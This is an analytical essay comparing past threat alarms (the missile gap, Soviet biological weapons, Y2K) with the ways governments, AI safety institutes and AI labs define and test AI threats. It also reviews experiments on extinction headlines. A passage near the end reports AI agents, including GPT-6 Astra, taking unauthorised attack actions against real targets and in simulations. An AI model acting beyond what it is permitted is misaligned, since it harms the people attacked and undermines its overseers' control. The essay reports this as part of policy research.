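The Air Force stood to gain from alarm about a Soviet missile build-up, since it operated the bombers and most of the missiles that would counter one. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* reported an Air Force proposal to double the planned ICBM force by adding 200 Atlas missiles, at a cost of about $2.5 billion over four years. The alarm also gave Democrats an argument against a Republican president, which John F. Kennedy used in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign.

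The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali says that the Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. Another panellist, John Prados, adds that they had recruited an American colonel with access to the secret estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what American intelligence believed. The bluff worked on some experts. According to Parkinson and Potter, CIA analysts in June 1959 accepted as fact his claim that mass production had begun. Khrushchev had good reasons to make his own weapons sound terrifying, and a company may also have reasons to make its own AI sound dangerous,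 so its warnings are not necessarily admissions against interest.

But interests explain only part of the error. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that a year earlier the Air Force had predicted 200 for mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so each service's figure suited its own interests. Parkinson and Potter similarly say that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported each service's short-term interests.

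The figure that suited the Army and Navy was closest to the truth, but it was still about twelve times too high. If the CIA had no stake in the number, the Air Force's interest explains at most the 50 missiles by which its estimate exceeded the CIA's, about a quarter of its total error. That calculation is a little generous to the Air Force, because the CIA was under outside pressure. In January 1960, senators who suspected its director, Allen Dulles, of playing down the threat asked him hostile questions for hours, and Parkinson and Potter think the hearing influenced the next few estimates.

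#### Where the rest of the error came from

In a 1968 talking paper included in its *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the CIA argued that intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". It blamed Sputnik, the burst of Soviet rocket tests, and the public comparisons with American plans. The CIA was defending itself, but it also admitted that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force and explained how.

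One reason was that defence planners needed a number. In a briefing note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts would have declined to give figures for a less important weapon. They felt they had to provide them for the ICBM, and politicians could then quote the figures without the analysts' doubts.

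Another factor was how analysts treated missing evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. Other analysts had calculated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to hide. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force generals insisted that large numbers of missiles could be in the unseen parts.

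They had a point, but each flight that found nothing weakened it. Suppose the Soviet Union had built ten bases in random places, and the planes had photographed 30 percent of the suitable land. The chance of missing all ten would be about 3 percent (0.7 to the tenth power). Real bases aren't placed at random, and an analyst can fail to recognise one in a photograph. Still, a long search that finds nothing is evidence, and the agencies gave it too little weight.

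The journalist Fred Kaplan's account, on the JFK Library panel, suggests that much of the missile estimate came from prior belief. In the mid-1950s the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. CIA economists showed that its factories couldn't be building nearly that many. The agencies then decided that the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead, and again expected 500, rather than concluding that Soviet aims were more modest than they had thought.

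British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated the ICBMs more accurately, though their estimates of medium-range missiles were poor for most of the period. The evidence therefore allowed conclusions other than the American one, and the two countries' analysts interpreted it using different assumptions.

#### How the count came in

In August 1960 a satellite in the American CORONA programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. Later satellites covered much more ground than spy planes had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. But US intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet missile strength for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to an intelligence memorandum later published by the State Department.

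In September the agencies issued the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. They projected 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would be about 250 by mid-1963.

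The same estimate that cut the ICBM figure confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for Soviet medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. That was essentially what the agencies had thought before. This is a good reason to trust the lower ICBM figure, since analysts who only wanted to reassure people would probably have cut both.

The missile search also shows how to avoid the detection effect. The government searched much harder and found far fewer missiles than it had expected. The search could show that missiles were absent because analysts recorded where they had looked, including areas of empty forest. If they had recorded only suspicious sites, taking more photographs could only have lengthened the list.

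Whether the people who warned of a missile gap were guilty of threat inflation depends on what they could have known. Kennedy had access to the intelligence, contrary to the old story, because Dulles briefed him on 23 July 1960. But the official projection of Soviet missiles was still in the hundreds then. When Kennedy said in October that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles, he was wrong, but he was roughly repeating what the agencies believed. Thielmann criticises him for preferring the Air Force's numbers to the administration's, and for implying that a new president could quickly change the balance. The charge of inflation fits the Air Force's dissent of September 1961 better, because the photographs were available by then.

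During the 1960s, American intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet ICBM force by about as much as they had overestimated it before, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, although the error was a smaller percentage of a much larger force. The belief that they always exaggerate, which arose from the missile gap, is therefore wrong. Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist, complained that the underestimates had lasted far longer than the "three years or so" of the missile gap. The Air Force wanted money in both decades, so that can't explain why the agencies went from overestimating to underestimating.

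The CIA attributes the later error to analysts' failure to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. If so, to the extent that fear of a gap enlarged the American force, it probably helped to enlarge the Soviet one too. The count of launchers settled only the claim about a gap. In September 1961 the agencies still thought that the few Soviet ICBMs were a grave threat to some American cities, and that most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines.

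### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The missile gap is easy to study because it was a famous alarm. Anyone who studies only famous alarms will miss the dangers that had few advocates, and will probably conclude that people exaggerate threats more often than they neglect them.

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Soviet leaders soon expanded their weapons programme in secret and put much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

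Western governments had some clues. In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. American officials suspected a leak, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors came to the United States in 1988 to present the meat explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked for a ban on biological weapons, found it plausible.

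Meselson had reasons to distrust his own government's accusations. In 1981 Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, had claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using a toxin weapon, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists examined samples and concluded that yellow rain was the droppings of wild bees. The American government had the same Cold War motive for this accusation, which was probably false, as for another that was true, so anyone who judged them by motive would have got one wrong. Supporters of the treaty also had a stake, because a huge violation would mean that their achievement had failed.

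During the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had little idea how large its biological weapons programme was. Aerial photographs helped much less than they had with missiles. An ICBM needs a launch pad, whose only peaceful use is launching spacecraft, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look the same from above as one that grows them for vaccines.

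The evidence came from people who had worked at Biopreparat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence about Biopreparat's real purpose and described efforts to make antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. The British and American governments raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where the staff had hidden much of the evidence. Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy chief, emigrated to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek, and gave a much fuller account.

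Defectors also have an interest in telling alarming stories, which can help them get asylum and an income. Alibek later made a career in biodefence, and some of his most frightening claims, such as the one that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with another virus, remain unconfirmed. But others supported the core of his account. Pasechnik, who held a different position in the organisation, had given it first. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and blamed the military for the deaths in Sverdlovsk, although this reflected badly on the state he had inherited.

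That same year Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk. The researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died further along the same line. This is better evidence than testimony because neither the KGB nor a defector could have controlled the wind. The finding is also more credible because Meselson had earlier leaned towards the opposite view.

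In the equations, T was high for almost two decades while A and P stayed low. In 1985, it would have been badly mistaken to dismiss germ weapons as a minor worry because so few people outside government were campaigning about them.

### The year 2000 problem

From the 1960s onwards, programmers often stored the year as two digits to save memory. A computer might then read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age, reject a payment or stop working. The fault was already causing failures before 2000. In 1997 a grocery near Detroit sued the supplier of its tills, which had crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

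Some forecasters expected the Y2K bug to cause power cuts, grounded aircraft and a recession, as well as crashed tills. Common estimates of worldwide spending on repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People who had done the repairs saw a success and sceptics saw a false alarm that had enriched consultants, and the outcome was consistent with both views.

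Preparation for the Y2K bug was uneven, which makes it easier to judge whether the spending was needed. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The US State Department was so worried that it let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia and some neighbouring countries over the new year, but neither Russia nor Italy had serious trouble. Within the United States, banks had spent heavily, while many small businesses and school districts had done little or nothing, and there was no wave of failures among them in January 2000. The Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons like these to argue that much of the spending had been wasted, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

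The comparison does refute the most extreme forecasts. If unrepaired computers had been enough to bring down a country's electricity and telephones, this should have happened somewhere that had neglected the repairs, but it did not.

The lack of serious Y2K failures in less prepared places is weak evidence that banks wasted their money on repairs, because greater danger leads to more preparation, just as it leads to more advocacy. Suppose a bank has 1,000 serious date faults and repairs 95 percent of them, while a school has 50 and repairs none. Both enter the new year with 50 faults and have equally quiet Januaries, although the bank's repairs prevented 950 failures. Banks had the most to lose because they depended on date calculations for interest, loans and payments, so they prepared the most. Russia had less at risk because it used fewer computers to run essential services, and its engineers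 could often fall back on manual controls.

Countries that did little to prepare also benefited from work done elsewhere. When a software company corrected a program for its American customers, its Italian customers could install the same correction. Countries that started late could use other countries' test results to see what had failed and skip equipment found to be safe, so a smaller budget went further. Low spending therefore didn't mean that a country's computers had not been fixed. Minor failures, such as a small firm losing a day's invoices in January, also probably went unreported.

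Failures in systems that had not been properly repaired are more informative. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong in the first months of 2000, so the laboratory told more than 150 women that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome when their risk was high. The Pentagon lost data from some of its reconnaissance satellites for several hours on New Year's Eve. These cases show that the fault could still do harm after all the publicity, but the harm was local, and staff could put it right once they noticed it.

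Many organisations looked for Y2K faults by copying an unrepaired program to a spare machine, setting the clock to January 2000 and recording what failed. If they had pooled the results, along with how serious each failure would have been and how quickly staff could have corrected it, economists could have estimated what the repairs were worth. Without such records, the reasonable conclusion is that the people who raised the alarm were right about the fault but wrong about collapse. Some of the repair money was clearly well spent, but nobody can say how much.

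### What made it possible to check

Satellite photographs settled the missile dispute because they could have either confirmed or refuted the estimates, and because the number of launch pads they showed didn't depend on any agency's budget. The correction came nearly four years after the first large estimate. Outsiders had no comparable way to measure the Soviet germ programme, which stayed largely hidden for about seventeen years, until a man who had helped to run it left the country. With the year 2000 problem, organisations had prepared to different degrees for the same deadline, so researchers could compare them within days. The comparison was poor, however, because organisations hadn't been randomly assigned to prepare.

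Some claims about AI can be checked in similar ways. Outsiders can test what a system can do if the company lets them run it, and employees can report what a company has concealed. For dangers that strike one firm or country at a time, such as fraud or a hospital software failure, comparing those that prepared with those that didn't can help check a warning. This comparison can't test a warning of human extinction, because prepared and unprepared countries would share the same fate.

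## How governments, scientists and laboratories define AI threats

People have to decide which dangers are worth testing for before they can test an AI system. Government departments, scientists and AI companies have all written down such decisions, so researchers can check whether a group's role predicts the threats it describes.

### Threats and risks in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. To find the government texts, they searched executive department websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

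Following Corry, the codes helped separate threat-based language, which describes an enemy to repel, from risk-based language, which describes a condition to manage. Across the 25 texts, "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Risk" appeared with "militarization" 27 times and with "regulation" 66 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report. "Militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67% respectively, and the report also referred to China 696 times. They think the institutions' mandates help explain these differences, since a security commission describes AI in terms of rivals and defence, while a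 White House that directs civilian departments describes it as something to regulate.

That is plausible, but the subject of each document could explain much of the difference. Biden's order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate memorandum, which he signed a year later. The highest reported share of "militarization" codings, 43.7%, was in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report by the Congressional Research Service. The service has no military mandate, and its analysts write for members of both parties on subjects ranging from farm subsidies to tax.

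Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the president's party matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. They call this inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders used mostly risk-based language. The date of the commission's report may also weaken the party explanation. Their reference list gives the 2019 interim report, but 696 mentions of China would be a lot for an interim report. If the count comes from the much longer final report of March 2021, their clearest example of threat-based language appeared under Biden.

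Counting words can also miss what a document does. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat this as ordinary politics, because makers of drugs and aircraft have similar duties. But Biden imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, so the order used the language of regulation while relying on a power Congress had created for national defence.

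#### What scientists say is at stake

In most of the scientific and technical texts, the referent object is humanity. The clearest examples are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statements describe "catastrophic" risks to humanity but recommend research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class them as risk-based. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war, although it recommends only that reducing the risk be a "global priority".

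There are exceptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in 2024 that the "free world" needed protection, above all from China. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, took a similar position.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and read the 81 that met their criteria. Many defined dangerous AI by comparing it with human beings, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed who owns the computers or how companies would use them.

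The choice of texts probably explains some of this. The search excluded preprints and company reports, where much technical work on AI safety appears, and that work usually concerns what a system does rather than whether it is conscious. The review's account of the political background also calls for caution, because Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although both men have publicly dismissed such fears.

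Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study, and they conclude that governments should prefer risk-based language. Their stake in the subject is no reason to doubt the counts, but the paper doesn't report how often a second coder agreed with the first.

Even perfect coding would show only a correlation between mandate and language. People who already worry about China may be more likely to join a national security commission, in which case the mandate attracted people with those beliefs rather than creating the beliefs. No one asked readers of the 25 texts what they believed before and after reading them. Because the researchers looked for documents about security and risk, the results can't show how much of the government's writing on AI concerned either topic.

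### The same words in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, extend the comparison to the European Union and China. They ask why governments that all talk about safety and risk regulate AI so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but don't say how many.

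A program moved a window 15 words wide through the cleaned texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Guo and Zhang scored each pair of terms by a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the two appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever appear together. Guo and Zhang then linked the associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction and measured how many links each term had.

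In the European network, the term with the most links was "high risk", a legal category that triggers duties under the AI Act, and "safety" was closest to "health". Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify. In the American network, "risk" had the most links and "safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability", so they conclude that the United States treats AI as an engineering system to improve. The Chinese network centred on *anquan*, which means both safety and security and was closest to "stability". They infer that China treats AI as infrastructure that the state must keep orderly.

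Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. This is close to constitution, the strong claim about how institutions make threats. Their own counts show that the evidence for it is uneven.

| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | Windows containing that term | Windows containing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 15 | 14 |
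| China | stability | 135 | 128 |

The American result rests on very little evidence. Because the 15-word window moves one word at a time, each use of a term falls inside 15 successive windows. "Employment", for example, occurs 16 times in the American texts and appears in 240 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, which implies that the American texts use each word once. NPMI gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near the paired term. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety" but scores 0.18, less than half the score of "robustness".

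The American texts may also represent one administration more than the country. Their most frequent term, "automated system", was the usual phrase in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The word "right" is also better connected in the American network than in the European one, which fits poorly with the theory that concern for rights distinguishes Europe.

The European result is much stronger, and it suggests how an institution can take up a warning without adopting its language. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. But neither extinction nor catastrophe is among the 49 terms that Guo and Zhang list for the EU. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, modelling it on laws for products such as machinery and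 medical devices. By the time of the speech, it was harder to rebuild the half-finished law around extinction risk than to mention that risk to Parliament.

Guo and Zhang go further and argue that technical adjustment can't reconcile the three systems. This doesn't follow from word counts, because two governments may use "safety" differently and still agree to run the same test on the same model. British and American officials did so with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and again in 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Those tests don't refute the argument, since China and the EU took no part, but they show that officials can agree on what to measure without first agreeing on a vocabulary. Guo and Zhang themselves warn that policy texts describe ideals, and that officials may enforce something else.

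### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each changed the mandate of an existing institute in 2025. Such changes are a better test than comparisons between different bodies, because most of the staff and equipment stay the same.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the UK government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed four areas of work: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

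On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as dangers the institute would study. The institute would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In 2023 ministers had described a threat to humanity, but Kyle spoke of protecting "our citizens – and those of our allies".

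Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Neither remark fits AISI's 2023 remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He said AISI would keep studying risks "from the models themselves", so loss of control stayed in the remit.

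Critics thought the change was real. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described a turn towards defence and national security. Fortune (2025) found Kyle's tone very similar to that of Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that week that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

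#### What the British institute published

The blog posts listed on AISI's website provide a rough check on who was right. About 25 date from the year before the renaming and about 70 from then until late October 2026.

No title or summary in the earlier posts mentions bias, although a set of demonstrations that AISI released in February 2024 included racially biased pictures from an image generator. So Kyle removed a subject on which AISI had published very little. Hogarth's account is a fair description of AISI's output, though not of its original remit.

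AISI continued to study other social harms after the renaming. A year earlier, it had hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead its work on societal impacts. Its *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still included "societal resilience" and "human influence" among six areas of risk. AISI later published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and why they flatter their users. Its Societal Resilience team listed concerns including self-harm among young people and trouble in schools. Officials could apparently still study many of the original social harms under a security mandate, as long as they didn't describe the work as being about bias.

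AISI's posts also reflect the new priorities, with some on the future of crime, on fraud, and on AI-generated images of child abuse. No earlier post had been about any of these subjects.

The timing of AISI's attention to cyberattacks doesn't fit its renaming. AISI was already testing models' cyber abilities in May 2024. After the change of name, it published hardly any posts on the subject for the rest of 2025, then about a dozen in 2026. In spring 2026, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. Attention rose when the systems became more capable, which seems to fit the view that advocates and officials mainly find threats. The mandate may still have helped by ensuring that AISI had the staff and tests ready.

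Blog posts are an imperfect measure of what AISI does, and counting them would make biological weapons, one of its main concerns, look minor. Ministers have put these weapons near the top of their lists since the renaming, yet very few posts deal mainly with biology. AISI's agenda says that it withholds details of its work on "dual-use science", which can serve both medicine and weapons.

#### The American version

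The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which were already familiar subjects in AI testing.

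The additions were mostly about other countries. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, check them for foreign influence and hidden backdoors, follow international competition, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the agenda he gave CAISI was also largely about national security.

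Britain and the United States differ most clearly on systems that misbehave on their own. Kyle wrote of danger from "the models themselves", while the Commerce Department mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its users would fit Kyle's description but not this part of the Commerce Department's.

Some published work did follow the new mandate. In late 2024 the old institute had joined its British counterpart in testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The new mandate included examining foreign influence, and within four months, in September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It included a measure of how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The mandate wasn't the only possible cause, because DeepSeek's success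 in January 2025 had given officials a reason to examine its models whatever the institute was called.

Carvao (2025) interprets the American renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Later policy partly supports this interpretation. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) lists the seven priorities that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. They include child protection, free speech and overriding state laws, but not algorithmic bias, transparency or environmental damage.

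### What companies test for

AI companies' lists of threats matter most, because their staff can test a model before anyone outside uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024. These frameworks name dangerous abilities, set levels for them and describe what the company will do when a model reaches each level. For example, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon might need stronger filters and better protection against theft.

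OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI cut its main list to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself by doing AI research. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

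These criteria are reasonable for a company looking for catastrophes, but they make other harms unlikely to qualify. Job loss could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still not qualify, because it would probably happen gradually. Bias would be unlikely to qualify either, although it can be measured. Smith cites a study of an algorithm in American hospitals that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients. Researchers produced that figure outside any company's safety framework, whereas companies report on the dangers listed in their frameworks with each major model, so journalists and officials can follow those results over time.

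The treatment of persuasion shows how much discretion companies have in choosing which risks to track. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its rules for models and users. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The two companies build similar systems and had access to much the same research, so the evidence can't have determined both decisions. AISI kept persuasion on its list and published a large study of it in *Science* that December, so the risk was still being measured after OpenAI stopped tracking it.

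In autumn 2026, the most important results companies reported still concerned weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. Anthropic had judged in June that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. It also estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. The lists of dangers may change again, since OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

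The measured size of an AI threat depends partly on how hard testers look for it. AISI found that models solved more difficult cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that lifting the limit also changed how fast the frontier appeared to advance. This resembles the detection effect, except that the extra computing reveals a real ability, which attackers with enough money could also use. But comparing an old model tested with little computing power to a new one tested with much more will overstate the rate of progress.

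In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute object to the companies setting the levels. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and others should decide how much of it the public should bear. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The companies define their levels by what a model can do, without specifying how many deaths anyone has agreed to accept.

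This is a strong objection to companies acting as judges of their own products. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they say that "AI safety" proponents use existential risk to speed up military adoption. That may fit companies that sell to armed forces, but it doesn't fit campaigners who asked those companies to pause. Starr's method also needs an estimate of deaths, which engineers could calculate for a reactor from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that helps to design a virus.

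Lists of AI threats can also change because of an incident. In 2026, during a routine test of cyber abilities, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The testers had set out to learn whether AI agents could attack a computer network, and also began counting how often the agents did so without permission.

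## Experiments on what warnings do to belief

An experiment can test whether people believe a warning, which counting words in official documents can't do. A researcher shows the warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. The two groups start out about equally worried, so a difference afterwards is probably due to the warning. In the equations for past alarms, random assignment makes advocacy (A) independent of the danger (T), so the difference in belief between the groups estimates γ, the effect of advocacy, even if nobody knows how large the danger is.

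### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk distracts ordinary readers from immediate harms. If so, someone who has just read about human extinction should care less about biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

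In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

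The extinction headlines raised worry about extinction. They increased ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. These increases are 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from simply being reminded of AI.

The distraction hypothesis concerns the ratings for immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing these harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they occurred.

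| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

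A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four P values below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of them is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one decrease, 0.42 points in Study 2, misses the significance cutoff by a thousandth, which is too small a margin to justify dismissing it. The effect is also plausible, because a biased hiring decision may well seem minor to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

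Study 3 is a better reason for doubt, since it was larger and found a small rise. But its P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as Study 2's but not a small one. The studies also differed in method. Each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them, and half of Study 2's participants were British. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent distraction, but their title states that there is none, which is a little stronger than their data support.

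Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally. Taken literally, this means human extinction would matter about as much as misinformation or job loss. Participants may have rated every serious harm near the top of the scale, or they may not have really imagined extinction.

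The ratings also don't require a choice that institutions have to make. A reader can rate two dangers higher at the same time, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics who complain of distraction are mostly talking about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, extinction talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. None of this depends on what the public believes after reading the news, so the Zurich experiments tested a simpler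 claim than most critics make.

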